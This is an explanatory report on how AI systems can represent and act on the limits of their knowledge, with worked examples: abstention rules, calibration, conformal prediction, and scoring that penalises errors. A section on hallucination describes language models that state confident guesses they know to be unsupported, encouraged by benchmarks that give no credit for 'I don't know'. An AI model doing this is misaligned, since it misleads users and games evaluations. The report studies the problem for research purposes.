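# How AI systems can represent the limits of what they know, and act differently beyond them

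## What it means for a system to know where its knowledge ends

An AI system that learns from examples sees a finite number of them, and people then use it on inputs for which those examples do not determine the right answer. Researchers in statistics, learning theory, computer vision and, more recently, language modelling have studied how such a system could indicate when its evidence is insufficient, and what it should do then. They do not always mean the same thing by "not knowing", so the term needs the careful definitions below.

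*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) retells the usual illustration, a story about tanks, as a parable. In the story, the US Army built a neural network (a program that adjusts many numerical weights until its outputs fit a set of labelled examples) to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It did so well on so little data that the researchers grew suspicious. They found that the network was sorting the pictures by brightness, because every picture of a Soviet tank came from a sunny day and every picture of an American tank from a cloudy one.

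Two rules fit those photographs perfectly: "Soviet if the tank has a Soviet shape" and "Soviet if the picture is bright". They also agree on any new picture of the same two kinds, but they give opposite answers for a Soviet tank under cloud, and nothing in the photographs favours either rule. Because a learner will tend to find whatever simple boundary separates its data, Taylor and colleagues do not count the network's use of brightness as a fault. They want a classifier that detects that its training data has no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and refers such cases to its user, but only when necessary.

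### Whether the tank story is true

The story of a neural network that seemed to recognize tanks but had learned some other difference between the photographs is probably not true, at least as people tell it. Taylor and colleagues take it from a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus. The original passage, quoted in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), calls the story a "legend" and describes pictures of woods with and without hidden tanks, not the tanks of two armies. A book Hubert Dreyfus published in 1992 repeats the passage almost word for word but omits the word "legend". *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the fullest search for a source, collects many versions of the story, none of which leads back to a primary source. They disagree on the decade, the country, the number of photographs, and whether the network had picked up on cloud, shadow or how the film was developed.

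The story has a plausible origin. In the early 1960s Laveen Kanal and a colleague worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs, well enough that the Army classified their final reports. At about that time the computer scientist Edward Fredkin heard a talk on a network that found tanks in pictures. In an email reproduced in the LessWrong post *machine learning and unintended consequences*, Fredkin recalls remarking at the talk that the picture with tanks was plainly sunny and the one without was plainly cloudy, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. Nobody appears to have tested his suggestion. The essay guesses that, as people retold the story, they began to describe the possible flaw as an actual one.

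The essay also argues that the tale exaggerates the danger for modern image networks, because their developers routinely vary the brightness of training pictures. That may be right about brightness, but there are better-documented examples of the general failure. Taylor and colleagues report one from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory prepared microscope slides of different bugs on different days. A classifier learned to use the size of the bubbles in the slides to tell the bugs apart, and did so with remarkable accuracy.

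A much larger case comes from chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled films from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the films from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network could identify which hospital a film came from more than 99.9% of the time. A network trained to detect pneumonia could therefore use the hospital as a shortcut, much like the weather in the tank pictures.

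The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC) measures how well the shortcut works. It is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Someone could rank the films by hospital alone, with Mount Sinai above NIH. About 91% of the pneumonia films in the pooled data come from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others come from NIH. For a random pair of one pneumonia film and one film without pneumonia, this ranking is right roughly 73% of the time. In another 25% of pairs, both films come from the same hospital, and the tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test films.

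Their trained network scored 0.931 on new films from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on films from a third, in Indiana. When they rebuilt the training data so that both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the original two. When they introduced a tenfold difference in rates, its score at the original hospitals rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. This is good evidence that the network was relying partly on which hospital a film came from. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports the same pattern in models whose positive and negative images came from separate collections. It also reports that some shortcuts hold at outside hospitals, so a test on outside data can miss them.

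### Supported knowledge, and two separate tasks

A system's supported knowledge is the set of answers or classifications that its training evidence is enough to settle. The knowledge boundary separates inputs on which the system's answer is supported from those on which it is not. For the tank network, a photo of a Soviet tank in sunshine lies inside the boundary, while one taken under cloud lies outside it.

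Under this definition, an answer can be correct but unsupported by the evidence, as when the network happens to call a cloudy Soviet tank "Soviet". The definition also depends on a judgement about which rules deserve consideration. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) points out that models learned from data are always hypothetical, never provably correct. The rule "Soviet in these particular photographs, American everywhere else" also fits the training photographs, and if it is allowed, the evidence doesn't settle how to classify even a new sunny Soviet tank. Evidence settles a question only once somebody has excluded rules like that one, and much of the disagreement in this field is about who excludes them and how.

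Training data are the examples a system learns from, such as the labeled tank photographs. A distribution is a source that produces each kind of example with some frequency. The tank photographs came from a distribution that produces only sunny Soviet tanks and cloudy American ones. Most of the theory assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. An input from a different distribution, such as the cloudy Soviet tank, is called out-of-distribution (OOD).

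A system represents the boundary of its knowledge if something in its internal state differs according to whether an input lies inside that boundary, and it acts on the boundary if its output changes accordingly. A system can represent the boundary yet rarely act on it. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested the language model Llama-3.1-8B on a large bank of obscure facts from Arabic Wikipedia. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a model's internal activations. Before the model had produced a word, the probe separated facts the model knew from facts it never got right with an AUROC of 0.95. Yet the model admitted ignorance on only 5.0% of the English questions it could not answer, and on 51.5% of the Arabic ones.

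It is easy to build a system that never gives a false answer but doesn't represent where its knowledge ends. One example is the degenerate model that replies "I don't know" to everything, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) mention in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

It is less clear what a successful probe shows. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) found that a cruder measure, how often five other models fail on an item, predicted a model's failure on that item better than probes did. So a probe may be detecting that a question is hard for models in general, which is useful to an engineer but is a poor record of what this particular model lacks.

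A system abstains when it declines to answer, whether by saying "I don't know", returning a special symbol or passing the case to a person. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) treats abstention as a matter of degree, since a system can also give a tentative guess with a disclaimer. In its scheme, a designer supplies three scores between 0 and 1: whether the question has an answer, how confident the model is in its response, and whether the question and response fit human values. The system abstains fully if any score is 0 and answers if all are 1. Otherwise, a rule chosen by the designer combines the scores. Keeping the first two scores separate matters because a model can be very confident about a question that has no answer.

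### Kinds of not knowing

A gap in a system's knowledge is a known unknown if the system registers it, and an unknown unknown if it does not. A classifier has a known unknown if it flags that its training data has no examples of Soviet tanks in cloudy weather. The network in the parable had the same gap but did not register it, so the gap was an unknown unknown.

Uncertainty can also be classified by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world, and epistemic uncertainty comes from missing evidence. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with two examples. Even the best possible model can only give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone who speaks no Swahili, asked whether "kichwa" means "head" or "tail", may also give each answer a 50% chance, but they could find the right one in a dictionary.

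Real cases mix the two kinds of uncertainty. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the example of a coin whose bias you don't know. Flipping it a thousand times would tell you a lot about its bias but wouldn't make the next flip any less random. The line between the two kinds also depends on how one describes the situation. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, and the uncertainty would then count as epistemic.

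Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes. The tank case shows that this depends on which data. A million more photographs of sunny Soviet tanks and cloudy American ones would leave the question exactly where it was. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, turns this into a proof with about the smallest example possible:

- Inputs take two values, 0 and 1, and there is a hidden fair bit J.
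- At input 0 the label is a fresh coin flip that has nothing to do with J. At input 1 the label equals J.
- All the training data come from input 0, and the system has to predict the label at input 1.

The uncertainty stays at one full bit however many training examples arrive, but a single example from input 1 removes all of it. The standard measure of epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information between the hidden fact and the label, or how much learning one would tell you about the other. The whole bit is epistemic by that measure, but none of it is by the textbook definition, since more training data never reduces it. Young proves that no classification of uncertainty can satisfy both the measure and the definition. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into the part that more of the same data removes and the part that only data from somewhere else removes, as with the cloudy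 Soviet tank.

Young shows that in a noisy version of the example, the number of training examples the learner needs grows like 1/η, where η is the share that comes from the missing region. If only one photograph in 100,000 comes from that region, the learner can find out almost nothing about it from a training set of a few thousand.

Calibration, finally, means that stated confidence matches how often the answers are right, so answers given at 70% are right 70% of the time. A system can be calibrated and still know little about individual cases. Where it rains one day in five, a forecaster who announces a 20% chance every day is well calibrated but knows nothing specific about tomorrow. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also quote a remark about forecasters that distinguishes confidence from evidence: one may be quite sure that the chance of rain is 50%, while another's estimate of 20% is shaky for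 lack of data, a difference that the percentages alone don't show.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

People often confuse four tasks. Uncertainty estimation measures how unsure the system is. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection checks whether the input is unusual. Calibrated abstention weighs how likely an answer is to be right against how bad a mistake would be, to decide whether answering is worth the risk. Representing known unknowns means identifying exactly what is missing. The table shows the correct result of each task for four inputs.

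| Input | How unsure? | Unusual input? | Worth answering? | What is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin toss | As unsure as possible | No | Give 50%; bet on heads only if the stakes allow | Nothing anyone could supply |
| An oddly styled but obvious picture of a dog | Hardly at all | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| The birthday of a familiar name, where the model never learned the date | Very | No | No | One date |
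| A question with a false premise | Possibly not at all | No | Not as asked; correct the premise | Nothing; the question is at fault |

No two rows are the same, and no column can replace another. A system that abstains whenever it is unsure would not answer the coin question, where "50%" is the best anyone could do, and one that abstains whenever an input looks strange would not answer the question about the dog.

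*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of out-of-distribution input. Some inputs come from a new source but belong to a known class, such as a cartoon dog shown to a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs. Others belong to a new class, such as an airplane shown to the same classifier, which has a correct label available for the cartoon dog but none for the airplane. The classifier's uncertainty does not reliably identify inputs from new classes. It may be uncertain whether a blurry but ordinary photograph shows a cat or a dog, and it may be confident about the airplane if the airplane shares the features it uses to tell cats from dogs.

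Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. Kalai and colleagues argue that models answer anyway partly because most tests give no credit for "I don't know". Text about people is full of birthdays, so a detector of unusual inputs should not flag the question. Asking more than once does reveal the model's uncertainty, because the answers differ. The model is missing one specific date, and a system that represented that gap could look the date up.

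The question "In which year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" has a false premise, because she won only two. A model may know the dates of both, so low confidence is the wrong signal to rely on. Wen and colleagues count refuting the query as a form of abstention, which is the right response here but would be useless for the birthday question. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tests five ways a question can go wrong: missing essential information, fabricated evidence, a value nobody can know yet, a fabricated entity and an impossible premise. Answering only "I don't know" would avoid a false answer in all five cases, but it would not tell the user whether to supply a missing detail, wait for the value to be known or drop the question.

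### A map of what a language model knows

For language models there is a more formal scheme. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*, sort knowledge into four types. They represent a piece of knowledge by the set Q of all question-and-answer pairs that express it. A tester can only try some of these, a smaller set Q̂. Write P(a | q) for the probability that the model gives to the correct answer a when asked q, and choose a threshold ε. The types are then:

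- Known however asked: P(a | q) > ε for every pair in Q̂.
- Known only under some prompts: P(a | q) > ε for at least one pair in Q, but P(a | q) < ε for at least one pair in Q̂.
- Unknown to this model: P(a | q) < ε for every pair in Q, although people know the answer.
- Unknown to any model: Q is empty, because nobody knows the answer and there is no pair to test.

Three nested boundaries separate the types. The innermost contains what the model gets right however the tester words the question. The middle one contains everything stored in the model's weights that at least one wording would bring out. The outermost contains what people know and can put into words.

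The category "known only under some prompts" is useful because it keeps us from mistaking the effect of a badly worded question for a missing fact. It also makes the next category, "unknown to this model", hard to establish. Nobody can try every wording in Q, so that label is always provisional.

The outermost boundary has a different problem. Li, Zhao and colleagues use "unknown to people" as a stand-in for "unknown to any model", and concede that there may be exceptions. A model that proves a theorem no person had proved is an exception, because it has knowledge that the scheme places beyond every model. The scheme also handles false premises badly. No correct pair exists for the third Nobel Prize, so the scheme classes the question as something nobody knows, even though many people and models know what is wrong with it.

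More importantly for this report, the scheme records whether a model answers correctly, not whether it registers its gaps. Li, Zhao and colleagues classify both "unknown" types as known unknowns and leave unknown unknowns undefined, calling them largely unexplored. By the definitions above, DeepSeek-V3's missing birthday is a known unknown only if something in the model marks it as missing. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) classifies by behaviour instead, counting a wrong answer to a question the model had not mastered as an unknown unknown. This is easy to score, but it merges the two tasks again, because a model that answers even though its activations mark a gap would look the same as a model with no internal sign of the gap.

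Researchers have proposed five main ways for a system to identify the limits of its knowledge. The system can answer only when its estimated chance of being right exceeds a threshold, which is set higher when an error would be worse. Distance methods compare a new input with the training data and flag it if nothing similar is there. A learner that works by disagreement keeps all the explanations that fit its data and treats an input as unsettled when they imply different answers, so it could flag the cloudy Soviet tank. Conservative concepts define a category narrowly around its known examples, so unusual cases fall outside it by default. Some researchers look inside language models for signals, already present after ordinary training, that distinguish what a model has learned from what it has not.

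## A threshold on the chance of being right

How sure a system should be before it answers depends on how much harm a mistake would do. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) gives the example of a general practitioner whose patient has ambiguous symptoms. The doctor can make a diagnosis and risk a catastrophic error, or refer the patient to a specialist, which will almost certainly take time and resources. A doctor who is 85% sure should probably go ahead if the treatment is harmless and refer the patient if it is dangerous.

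On the strongest version of this view, a system needs to know only its probability of being right. An unusual input or a missing fact matters only because it lowers that probability, so an accurate probability already accounts for it. The system also doesn't need to know much about the subject. Kalai and colleagues point out that a small language model that knows no Māori can simply say "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some Māori has to work out how confident to be.

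### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs d, a number between 0 and 1. A system with probability p of being right pays 1 − p on average if it answers and d if it abstains. Answering is cheaper when 1 − p is less than d, so the system should answer only when

p ≥ 1 − d.

If abstaining costs a fifth as much as an error, the system should answer when it is at least 80% likely to be right.

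C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out the optimal policy in 1957 for machines that read printed characters on cheques, and returned to it in a 1970 paper. Agrawala (1977) reprints both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. Here d is the cost of abstaining as a share of the cost of an error, both measured relative to the cost of a right answer. If a misread cheque costs a bank $50 and a clerk's time to check it costs $1, d is 0.02, and the machine should read a character only when it has at least a 98% chance of being right. Chow also allowed for some errors being worse than others, since reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine. The system then calculates the expected cost of each possible answer and of abstaining, and chooses the option with the lowest.

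Chow's 1970 paper gives an example in which a system sees a number and has to name its source, A or B. The two sources are equally common. Numbers from A are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and numbers from B are spread evenly between 0.5 and 2.5. Only numbers between 0.5 and 1 could come from either source. They make up three eighths of the total, and two thirds of them come from A. If the system answers "A" for all of them, a third of those answers are wrong, which is one eighth of all the numbers it sees. If it abstains on them, it makes no errors, but it gives up two right answers for every wrong one it avoids. Under Chow's rule, it should abstain on them when d is below 1/3 and answer when d is above 1/3.

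Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the abstentions, without checking any answers. When d falls slightly, the system stops answering the inputs on which its chance of error was very close to d, so each extra abstention removes d errors on average. No errors are left when d reaches 0, so adding up the errors removed along the way gives the error rate. The calculation works only if the probabilities are right, and Chow suggested using it to test them. If the predicted trade-off between errors and abstentions does not match the observed one, the assumed probabilities need revising.

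A system can follow the rule without knowing exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when d is 0.2, it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. The system only has to determine whether the probability is above or below 0.8.

### Answering less often to be wrong less often

Many designers cannot put a price on abstaining, but they can still decide how many errors they will tolerate or how many inputs the system must handle. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener developed a theory of this in 2010 under the name selective classification, and Yonatan Geifman and El-Yaniv extended it to deep neural networks in 2017. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those. The system ranks inputs by confidence and answers from the top down. For an invented set of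 1,000 inputs, the results might look like this:

| Inputs answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20% | 2 | 1.0% |
| 400 | 40% | 10 | 2.5% |
| 600 | 60% | 30 | 5.0% |
| 800 | 80% | 80 | 10.0% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 170 | 17.0% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) describes two common ways to pick a point on it. A designer who will accept at most 5% errors picks the largest coverage that stays within that limit, which here is 60%. One who has to answer at least 80% of inputs picks the lowest error rate available, which is 10%. If somebody does assign a loss d to each abstention, with an error counting as 1, Chow's rule picks the point. At d = 0.2 the total losses for the five rows are 162, 130, 110, 120 and 170, so the system should answer 600 inputs and abstain on the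 rest. It would get a quarter of the next 200 wrong, so answering them would add more loss than abstaining, which counts as only a fifth of an error each time.

The curve depends only on how confidence ranks the inputs. A score of 0.99 on answers that are right 80% of the time does no harm if more reliable answers score even higher. This is why *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) can add an uncertainty score to a trained classifier and then move along the curve by changing the threshold, without retraining. The designer still needs labelled examples to find where a given threshold lies on the curve.

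Applying Chow's rule directly to the probabilities a network outputs is riskier. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that the rule solves the problem when the true probabilities are known, but that these are especially hard to estimate with deep networks.

### Measuring and repairing calibration

In 1982 the statistician A. P. Dawid set a strict standard, under which calibration has to hold separately at every level of confidence. Nobody has enough answers to check every level, so researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

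ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a system gives 600 answers at an average confidence of 90%, of which 80% are right, and 400 at 60%, of which 55% are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

The usual fix is temperature scaling, which Chuan Guo and colleagues popularised in 2017 after finding that modern networks tended to be overconfident. A classifier gives each class k a raw score z_k, then turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z_k). Temperature scaling uses exp(z_k / T) instead, where T is a single number chosen so that the probabilities best fit a held-out set of labelled examples. With two classes and raw scores of 4 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 98% without scaling and 88% at T = 2. The top class stays on top, so accuracy does not change. With only two classes,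 the ranking of inputs by confidence does not change either, so the risk-coverage curve stays the same. But the method helps anyone who wants to apply a threshold such as 0.8 directly to the probabilities.

A low calibration error is not evidence that a system rarely says false things. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives two extreme cases. A model that always answers wrongly and always reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. A model that reports 0% confidence but always answers correctly has the worst possible calibration error, yet it never hallucinates (states a plausible falsehood as fact).

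### A guarantee that does not need good probabilities

Conformal prediction, which grew out of work by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, gives up on making the model's probabilities correct. It returns a set of labels instead of one, and guarantees how often the set contains the right label. In the simplest version, split conformal prediction, the steps are:

1. Train a classifier on part of the data and set aside n labelled examples that it has not seen.
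2. Score each of those examples as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, so that a high score marks a bad miss.
3. Choose a tolerated error rate α. Let k be (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and let q be the k-th smallest score.
4. For a new input, return every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 examples and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.75, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.25. For a picture that the classifier rates as 60% dog, 30% cat and 10% fox, the set contains dog and cat.

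The set contains the right label with probability at least 1 − α if the new example and the n examples set aside are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new example's score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it falls among the k smallest with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. This holds for any classifier, though a bad one returns larger sets.

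A natural policy is for the system to answer when the set has one label and abstain otherwise. Roboticists have used such sets to decide when a robot should ask for help. But the guarantee covers all the sets together, not the single-label sets on their own. Suppose that for 800 of 1,000 inputs the system returns every possible label, which is always correct but useless, and for the other 200 it returns a single label that is wrong half the time. The sets contain the right label in 900 cases, which meets the 90% guarantee, but half of the answers the system gives are wrong.

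### Why a language model produces a date it does not know

Kalai and colleagues applied this reasoning to language models in their 2025 preprint and published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026. Their argument covers both pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and the later training and testing that turn it into a product.

For pretraining, they show that producing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. Take all plausible texts and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Now set a classification test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training source, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take the test: count a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

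error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is the gap between the share of the model's output above the cut-off and the share of text from the training source above it. Standard pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if δ is above zero, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

The proof deals with two kinds of mistake on the test. The first is classifying an error as valid. This happens when the model gives the error a probability above 1/|E|. The test includes that error with a probability of 1/(2|E|), so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears in the test. The second is classifying a valid text as an error, which happens when the model gives the text too little probability. When δ is near zero, the model puts about the right total probability below the cut-off. The valid texts there can account for very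 little of that total, so most of it must go to errors.

The bound is tight in the following example. Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, which is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects every item on the test and gets half of them wrong. With δ equal to zero, the formula then gives a minimum error rate of 363/364, just below the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

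To estimate how often such questions come up, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's: the share of items seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people the model has never met, and it should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had an earlier form of this result, without prompts or the option of abstaining. The full bound subtracts several terms from the singleton rate (the share of facts seen once), and they are not always small:

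error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. With a singleton rate of 20% and a hundred million examples, it guarantees an error rate of about 18%, less δ. With a million examples it guarantees less than 8%, and with ten thousand it guarantees nothing. The figure of 20% is therefore what the bound approaches in a very large body of text.

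This theorem is compatible with Chow's rule, even though it says that a calibrated model has to make errors, because "calibrated" has a different meaning here. A small δ means that the model produces text about as often as the source does, whether or not its confidence in a particular answer is right. The model that spreads its probability over 365 dates accurately represents what it doesn't know. It errs because it picks a date anyway, which any sensible threshold would prevent.

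Kalai and colleagues therefore deny that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answers only what it can with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never hallucinates. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. They list all computable models and all inputs, then define a truth that differs from the first model's output on the first input, the second model's output on the second input, and so on, so that every model is wrong somewhere. But their proof counts any output other than the true answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know". It shows that no model can answer everything correctly, but a model could still avoid ever stating a falsehood.

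### Tests that reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to withhold its guesses, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's tests discourage this. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer. Guessing a random birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point and "I don't know" has none, so a model gets the highest expected score by always guessing. In Chow's terms, d equals 1 and the threshold is zero.

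They checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains factual errors, so a hallucination may score higher than an honest refusal.

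Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, although it made more than three times as many errors. When both models were told that only right answers would count, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

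Their remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence that the question asks for. An answer with probability p of being right then scores

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.) An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should withhold it, while one with an 80% chance scores +0.2.

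This is Chow's rule with d = 1 − t, and exam boards have used similar penalties for years. Kalai and colleagues' contribution is to propose stating the penalty in the prompt, and doing so in the benchmarks that developers already compete on. They argue that separate hallucination tests cannot outweigh hundreds of mainstream tests that reward guessing.

They tried the idea in February 2026 on four leading models of the time, using a simple guard against hallucination. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The table shows average scores on SimpleQA without the guard and then with it.

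| Model | Plain accuracy, scoring not stated | Stated penalty of 1 per error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who judges by accuracy would drop the guard, and one who judges by the penalised score would keep it. This is good evidence about which system ranks higher on a scoreboard, but weaker evidence that scoreboards cause hallucination, because nobody in the experiment trained a model on the new scores. Other researchers have built such penalties into the training reward. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so a model that behaves well when the prompt states the penalty might still misjudge the stakes when it doesn't.

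The results at higher penalties fit less well with the view that a probability is all a system needs. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the guard, which is worse than a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored. They answered too often even though they had been told the exact threshold, so either their estimates of their own chances of being right were too high or they did not act on those estimates.

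### Calibrated on average, wrong on a rare group

Better estimates would help, but calibration is an average over some distribution of inputs, and an average can hide a great deal. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions, each with 90% confidence:

| Group | Questions | Right answers | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 950 | 880 | 92.6% | 90% |
| Rare | 50 | 20 | 40% | 90% |
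| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 90% |

The system is perfectly calibrated overall, with an ECE of zero, so temperature scaling has nothing to correct. Yet it is wrong on 30 of the 50 questions in the rare group. Under Chow's rule with d = 0.2, it answers every question, and those 30 errors add 30 to its loss. Abstaining on all 50 would have added only 10. Conformal prediction does not rule this out either, since a method guaranteed to succeed on 90% of all inputs can meet that guarantee while succeeding only 40% of the time on a group that makes up one input in twenty.

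A system can also be calibrated from base rates alone, like the forecaster who predicts a 20% chance of rain every day. A program that ignored the lungs in the pneumonia films and gave every film its hospital's overall rate of pneumonia would be perfectly calibrated on the pooled data, but its predictions would be useless for a patient in Indiana.

A defender of the threshold can reply that these systems lack an accurate estimate of their probability of being right. The true figure for a question in the rare group is 40%, and a system that had it would abstain. That is correct, but any question belongs to many groups, with a different success rate in each, so somebody still has to decide which group's rate counts as the system's probability of being right.

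Once someone has identified the group, it is straightforward to measure calibration separately for it or give it its own threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a threshold for each class, with good results on remote-sensing images. This would not help with a rare group whose members are spread across the classes. Smaller groups also provide fewer examples to measure. A set of 1,000 labelled examples contains about 50 from a group that makes up 5% of inputs, and about one from a group that makes up 0.1%.

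The network in the Soviet tank parable could be right on 99% of new photographs from the same source as its training photographs, report 99% confidence and pass every calibration test. The photographs it is later given in the field would not be exchangeable with those, so the conformal guarantee would lapse too, and the network's record of right and wrong answers would not reveal the lapse.

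## Distance from the training data

The tank network would calculate its confidence about a Soviet tank under cloud with the same weights it uses for any other photograph, although it had never trained on anything similar. Many researchers conclude that a system should check whether an input resembles its training data before relying on its own probabilities. The survey *Learning and the Unknown* states that "uncertain is not unknown" and adds that a system can be confident about unknown inputs.

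### Open space

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) formalised this view. It distinguishes closed-set problems, where the training data include every class the system will encounter, from open-set problems, where new classes appear later. For example, a biologist may want a system to recognise one species of fish, but nobody can collect examples of everything else a camera might record.

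Their illustration is a classifier that learns to tell dogs from birds and frogs. A standard method places a flat boundary midway between the dogs and the rest, and everything on the dogs' side then counts as a dog, however far it is from any dog in the training data. A raccoon falls on that side, so the classifier calls it a dog. Scheirer and colleagues see no good basis for any label far from the known examples, so they treat labels there as a risk:

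open space risk = (volume labelled "dog" that is far from the training dogs) / (total volume labelled "dog").

They measure both volumes inside a large ball to keep them finite. The learner minimises a weighted sum of this risk and its errors on the training data.

Suppose the classifier uses a single measurement, with birds and frogs between 0 and 2, dogs between 4 and 6, and the boundary at 3. If measurements can run up to 103, the classifier labels everything from 3 to 103 "dog". Of those 100 units, 98 contain no training dogs, so the open space risk is 0.98. Scheirer and colleagues add a second boundary on the far side of the dogs. With that boundary at 7, the classifier labels only 4 units "dog", 2 of which contain no training dogs, and the risk falls to 0.5. Bendale and Boult (2016) later extended the idea to deep networks with OpenMax, a layer that estimates the probability that an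 input belongs to none of the known classes.

The formula doesn't settle what counts as "far", or which measurements to use. Most of the later difficulties come from those two choices.

### Confidence far from the data

An ordinary classifier's probabilities for the known classes add up to 1, so it has no probability left over for "none of these". One might still hope that the probabilities even out far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that they usually do the opposite in networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The argument has four steps:

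1. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, the raw score of every class is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
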